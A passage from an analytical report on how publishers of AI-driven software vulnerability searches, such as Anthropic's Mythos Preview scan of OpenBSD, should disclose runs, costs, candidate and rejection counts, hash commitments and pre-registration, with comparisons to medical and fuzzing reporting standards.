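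Overlap also affects what a second tool is worth to someone who has already used the first. The CrossHair system cost at least $2,821, including the rule-writing, or about $2.70 for each of its 1,050 bugs. But the direct search, which cost about $0.90 per bug, had already found 738 of those. The remaining 312 would have cost about $9 each for someone who had already run the direct search.

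## What a publisher should disclose, and what may stay private

About fifteen facts would settle many disputes over AI vulnerability counts, and publishers usually have most of them already. The table below lists them and fills them in for the search in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, using the launch post by Carlini and colleagues. "Blank" means the post doesn't give the information.

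### A minimum report, filled in for OpenBSD

| Item | What to state | Anthropic's OpenBSD search |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Who chose them, when and why | General reasons for concentrating on memory-safety flaws |
| Targets scanned | Number, versions and size | One operating system; version and number of files blank |
| Empty scans | Targets with no confirmed finding and, separately, code the system never analysed | Blank |
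| Runs | All of them, including failed and blocked runs | About 1,000 |
| Model and settings | Model version, prompt, tools and limits | Mythos Preview in Claude Code, with the gist of the prompt; limits blank |
| Spending | The total, and what it covers | Under $20,000 |
| Human hours | Set-up, checking and reporting | Blank |
| Candidates | Number before any filter | Blank |
| Duplicates | Number merged, and the rule for merging | Blank |
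| Reviewed | Number checked, and how reviewers picked them | Most severe first; number blank |
| Rejected | Number, with reasons | Blank |
| Judge | Who decided what was real | A second copy of the model, then contractors for the most severe findings |
| Reported | Number sent to maintainers, by severity | At least one; total blank |
| Fixed | Number, and what counts as fixed | At least one; total blank |
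| Cut-off date | Date on which the counts stop | Blank |

Anthropic published the number of runs and the total cost, which many announcements omit. But six of the fifteen rows are entirely blank, and some of the missing figures would have taken almost no effort to collect. Each run ended with either a statement that no bug existed or a bug report. Counting the two kinds of answer would have shown how many runs found no bug and how many candidate bugs the others produced.

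The "several dozen more findings" that the post mentions don't clearly belong in any row, because Carlini and colleagues don't say whether a person had checked them or whether they had passed the model's own final filter. Pesoli and colleagues concluded that the model use in the search could have been cheap, while the search's full cost per usable finding "remains underspecified".

Most of the rows from runs to fixes follow a list of 16 reporting fields that Pesoli and colleagues proposed in May 2026. Their list also includes how long the system took to reach its first useful finding and how much engineering went into the scaffold. But it has no field for the number of targets, the identity of the judge or the cut-off date, so a company could complete the list without revealing how many projects it had searched.

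*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) draws the distinction between empty scans and unanalysed code, and catalogues ways that scanning systems silently lose code or findings. A system may not recognise a file type, may reach a limit partway through a project, or may fail to read a model's reply when it checks a candidate. If it then reports nothing, the user can't tell this from a clean result.

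A publisher should show how the total number of flaws found grew over repeated runs, because a buyer who sees only the total after 1,000 runs can't tell what 100 would have found. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover real flaws that AI systems found. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at all, it did so in only some of four identical passes. The paper recommends that publishers report cumulative results together with the number of findings sent to reviewers.

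A publisher should also state what each count measures. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in mobile apps, does this in a table. It lists 24 reference vulnerabilities, 19 that AI agents recovered, 23 that nobody had publicly reported before, 12 of those that maintainers validated, and six with public CVEs. The researchers disclosed the 23, and the paper keeps them separate from the agents' scores. Otherwise, a reader could easily credit the agents with 23 new vulnerabilities.

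A publisher should also define "fixed", especially when an AI system also writes the patch. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a 1Password study in which AI systems fully resolved complex vulnerabilities 26% of the time. A later review of the same study found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw. Both figures can be right, because a patch can block one exploit and leave the vulnerability open to others.

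### Flow diagrams in medicine

Medical researchers have standard ways to report how many people reached each stage of a study. Those who follow CONSORT, a set of reporting standards for randomised trials that dates from 1996, include a diagram of how many people they assessed, how many entered each group, how many dropped out and how many they analysed. Those who follow STARD, its counterpart for diagnostic tests, report how many people took the test, what results they got, and how many then had a more reliable check.

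STARD is the closer match. The AI system is like the diagnostic test, and review by the maintainer or outside firm is like the more reliable check. Unreviewed candidates are like patients who tested positive but never saw a specialist. The analogy fails for negative results, because doctors can examine people who tested negative, but nobody can establish that a large program has no remaining flaws.

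Here is how such a diagram might look, as a table, for an invented company that scans open-source projects:

| Stage | Number | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 40 | |
| Projects scanned | 37 | 3 that would not build |
| Runs, ten per project | 370 | |
| Candidates | 65 | 290 runs that reported no bug and 15 that reached the spending limit |
| Distinct candidates | 40 | 25 duplicates |
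| Candidates reviewed | 30 | 10 still waiting |
| Confirmed findings | 18 | 12 rejected |

If the 18 findings are in seven projects, the company could truthfully announce "18 vulnerabilities in seven projects". The table also shows that 30 of the scanned projects have no confirmed finding yet and that reviewers rejected 12 of the 30 candidates they checked. An accidental omission is also easier to spot in the table because the numbers have to add up.

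### Vulnerability databases and fuzzing papers

People who compile vulnerability statistics described most of these problems before language models could find anything. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, drew on their experience of running two vulnerability databases. They named four sources of bias:

- selection bias, in which software and which kinds of flaw researchers look for
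- publication bias, in how much of their work they publish
- abstraction bias, in whether a database gives ten flaws one identifier or ten
- measurement bias, in how people verify flaws and rate their severity

In one example, a single researcher using a simple method caused a spike in reports of one type of flaw in August 2008. Someone who saw only the totals could have concluded that software had become less secure.

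In 2018, Klees and colleagues advised fuzzing researchers to repeat their experiments, run each one for 24 hours, apply a statistical test and count bugs instead of crashes. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked 150 fuzzing papers published from 2018 to 2023. In 55% of them, at least one experiment had fewer than ten trials, and 63% used no statistical test. The earliest papers came out too soon to benefit from the advice, but the results suggest that a voluntary checklist changes practice slowly, even among specialists.

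Schloegel and colleagues also looked at what CVE claims in papers were worth. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed a total of 662 CVEs. The researchers randomly chose 35 of those papers and traced all 339 CVEs they claimed:

| Status | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 145 | 43% |
| Reserved, with the details still hidden | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the maintainers | 69 | 20% |
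| Invalid | 37 | 11% |

The 43% makes the claims look a little worse than they were, because outsiders could not judge the 88 reserved entries. Excluding those entries, 58% were valid. But some failures were serious. One paper claimed seven vulnerabilities in widely used browser engines, but the developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

Schloegel and colleagues think the pressure to show real-world impact drives researchers to collect CVEs. They recommend that authors describe their triage clearly and let maintainers request the CVEs. They don't think a paper should need CVEs to prove that a fuzzer is useful. Companies that sell scanners have at least as much reason to collect CVEs as researchers do.

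### Current rules ask about findings, not scans

The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, has come closest to setting rules for AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. They would have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, check for duplicates and contact the supplier before publishing. These duties all concern individual findings, so a company could fulfil them without disclosing how many projects it scanned or how many candidates it rejected.

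There is a reasonable case for that limit. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on July 30, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that the programme exists to give flaws names, and argued against using the total number of CVEs as the main measure of risk. An organisation that names flaws doesn't need to know how efficiently someone found them. People at the forum complained about false positives and duplicates, but the organisers had called it to hear about such problems, not to announce a policy. The pilot is due to end after six months with a formal review of its value and the work it creates. Participants' rejection totals would be useful evidence for that review.

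Other guidance goes further on some points but is not binding. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, advises researchers who use AI to find and disclose flaws, as well as maintainers. A post on the Eclipse Foundation's blog argues that maintainers need to know how an AI agent reached its conclusion, including its instructions, the code it could see, its tools and the number of attempts it made. The number of attempts is a denominator, but maintainers would get it only for searches that led to a report.

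Older disclosure guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, mainly covers getting reports to the people who can fix the flaws. Several academic conferences have reviewers test a paper's code, but this was optional for authors in the years Schloegel and colleagues studied. None of these rules or guidelines requires a publisher to give the totals in the minimum report.

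Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will label reports that come from AI, generally have a person confirm them, and agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large numbers. It does not commit Anthropic to publishing totals, so the company's dashboard is voluntary and Anthropic could stop updating it.

### What a hash commitment proves

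A publisher can prove that it has an unpatched flaw without revealing what the flaw is. Anthropic does this on its dashboard's ledger in four steps:

1. It writes the finding up as a file in a fixed format. The file includes the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public hash function that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string.
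3. It publishes the string, called a hash, with the date, and keeps the file private.
4. Once the deadline for disclosure has passed, it publishes the file. Anyone can then run the file through the same function and check that the result matches.

This works because nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to create two different files with the same hash. But the description needs enough detail to be hard to guess. If a file said only "buffer overflow in curl", an attacker could hash a list of likely phrases and look for a match.

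A matching hash proves that the file existed when Anthropic published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the flaw is real, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the committed files "could be empty". The discovery date inside the file and the claim that an AI system made the discovery also rest on the publisher's word.

Hashes can't show what a publisher left out, either. The April launch post claimed thousands of serious flaws but had hashes for only 15 documents, and some flaws had two documents each. The ledger covers much more, and Anthropic never removes a hash from it, so withdrawn findings stay visible as withdrawals. But in November it had about 7,300 entries, compared with nearly 38,000 candidates, and a scan that finds nothing produces no hash.

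Anthropic could record more failures by publishing a hash of each candidate vulnerability as soon as the model produces it. Readers could then count every candidate that was later rejected. To count scans that found nothing, they would need a record made before the search began.

### Registering a scan in advance

Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients since 2005. If a registered trial never reports a result, outsiders can at least see that it is missing. A company could register a vulnerability scan in the same way by recording, before the first run:

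- the targets and their versions
- the number of runs and the spending limit
- the model, prompt and tools
- what will count as one finding, and who will judge it
- the date on which it will publish the results

The invented company would then have to account for all 40 projects it searched, instead of presenting the seven with findings as the only ones. If Anthropic had registered its OpenBSD search along with its other searches that spring, readers would know whether OpenBSD was one of three operating systems it searched or one of thirty.

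The list of project names can stay private at first. The company could publish the number of projects and a hash of the list, then reveal the list once maintainers have fixed the flaws. Someone else should keep the register, because a company that kept its own could prepare ten lists and reveal only the one with the best results.

A company could still cheat by scanning everything privately and then registering only the projects where it had found something. Registering a future release of the software would help a little, but most of the code in a new release is usually old. An auditor could do more by checking the billing records for the model, which would show earlier runs. When the company scanning the code also owns the model, the auditor would need its internal usage records instead.

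Registration works best for searches that can be planned in advance. Xiao and colleagues' scan of smart contracts would have been easy to register because it filtered the contracts by fixed rules and ran the model once on each. A researcher who spends a month following one odd function through a program can't predict where the search will go, but can still publish the hours and money spent and label the work as exploratory.

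### Reasons for withholding, and how far they reach

The strongest reason for secrecy is that attackers could use the details of an unpatched flaw, but that reason is temporary. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. Its deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. It may extend these periods, and it generally withholds full technical details for another 30 days after a patch. A company can still say on the first day that it made, for example, 1,000 runs and rejected 60 candidates.

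A publisher can report how many bugs were found without identifying them. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that its partner Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in Cloudflare's most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and kept the details of each bug private. But Anthropic gave no figure for the false positive rate, writing only that Cloudflare's team considered it better than that of human testers.

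Security firms that scan software under contract often can't name their clients, but they can still publish totals under neutral labels. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study that uses undisclosed vulnerabilities, replaces the types of weakness with anonymous labels in its public tables but keeps all counts, including the unknowns. Readers can reproduce the tables from the released data but can't rerun the experiments because the code and the agents' logs are available only under controlled access. A firm with only two or three clients would have to combine their results or delay publishing them, since people in the industry might otherwise guess who the clients were.

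A prompt or scaffold may be a trade secret that took months to develop, and Pesoli and colleagues accept that it can stay private. Exact spending could reveal a discount that a company negotiated with its model supplier, but the company can avoid this by publishing a ceiling, such as Anthropic's "under $20,000". A high rejection rate is also commercially sensitive, but buyers need it to decide whether to use the product, and maintainers need it to decide whether to accept its reports.

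Commercial secrecy can distort public statistics even when nobody intends it to. Christey and Martin describe a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then began keeping later ones private to give his new business an advantage. They expected articles comparing yearly totals to miss this reason for the change.

Keeping most of these records takes little work, because software can log runs, tokens and candidates automatically. Human hours are harder to record, but an estimate is enough. Leano, for example, writes that testing one of Xint's findings usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, testing the 17 critical candidates in OpenSSL would have taken about four to six hours, and testing all 411 would have taken roughly 100 to 140. Publishers seldom know how long maintainers spend on a report, and they can say so.

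Records can be impossible to reconstruct later. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* used human reviewers to spot-check some of the labels that a model assigned, but the records don't show exactly which labels they checked or what they decided, so nobody can calculate how accurate the labels were.

A less obvious reason for withholding figures is that disclosure invites criticism. VulnCheck built much of its case against Anthropic from Anthropic's own ledger. A rival that published only its successes would have given critics no such material. Publishers can reduce unfair criticism, though not eliminate it, by defining each number where it appears. Voluntary disclosure will probably remain rare unless buyers, conferences or journalists start asking everyone for the same figures.

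### When a total gives something away

Publishing the total number of flaws found can help an attacker if the total covers only a small piece of software. Suppose one of 100 small libraries has a serious unpatched flaw, and an AI search costing $500 per library would find it. An attacker who doesn't know which library has the flaw would spend about $25,000 on average to find it. If a company announces it has found one critical flaw in a particular library, the cost falls to $500. The same announcement about Windows would hardly help, because Windows is enormous and everyone already assumes it has unknown flaws.

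Attackers can also subtract one total from another. If a company reports 40 unpatched flaws across ten named projects and then 37 across nine of them, the tenth has three. Attackers can also use a list of projects without confirmed flaws to work out which projects have them. If the invented company had publicly registered its 40 projects by name and then immediately named the 30 where it confirmed nothing and the three that would not build, attackers would know that the other seven had flaws.

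In each case, the company can solve the problem by publishing less detail for a while. It can combine small projects into one group, give only the number of scans that found nothing, and release the names after the last embargo ends. It doesn't need to withhold the number of runs, the total spending or the overall rejection rate.

### Ways to game the report

Once readers start comparing these numbers, publishers will have reasons to make them look better without improving the scanner. The simplest way is to report one bug as several. Schloegel and colleagues found six CVEs for a single bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine. The engine's maintainers had never acknowledged the bug.

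Automatic counting can greatly inflate the number of bugs reported. Klees and colleagues found that nine later patches to one program fixed all 57,142 crashing inputs that a popular fuzzer's standard rule had counted as different. Counting separate fixes is therefore safer than counting crashes or identifiers, although one patch may fix several bugs. A publisher that states its counting rule before the scan can't choose the most flattering one afterwards.

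Discarding weak candidates before the count begins is harder to detect, and it can raise precision while hiding the real flaws that were discarded. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates, of which 80 are real flaws. A second model keeps 100 candidates, of which 70 are real. Precision rises from 8% to 70%, but ten real flaws are lost, and a reader who sees only the 100 won't know about them. Publishers should therefore start counting at the first output that describes a possible flaw, and report how many candidates enter and leave each filter.

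A company can get around even that rule by telling the model to report a flaw only when it is certain, so the model will drop doubtful candidates without ever listing them. The cost per independently confirmed finding is harder to manipulate this way, because the company pays for every run whether or not it counts the candidates. The company could still leave out earlier spending by calling the first scans "development", so it should register a target before running anything on it.
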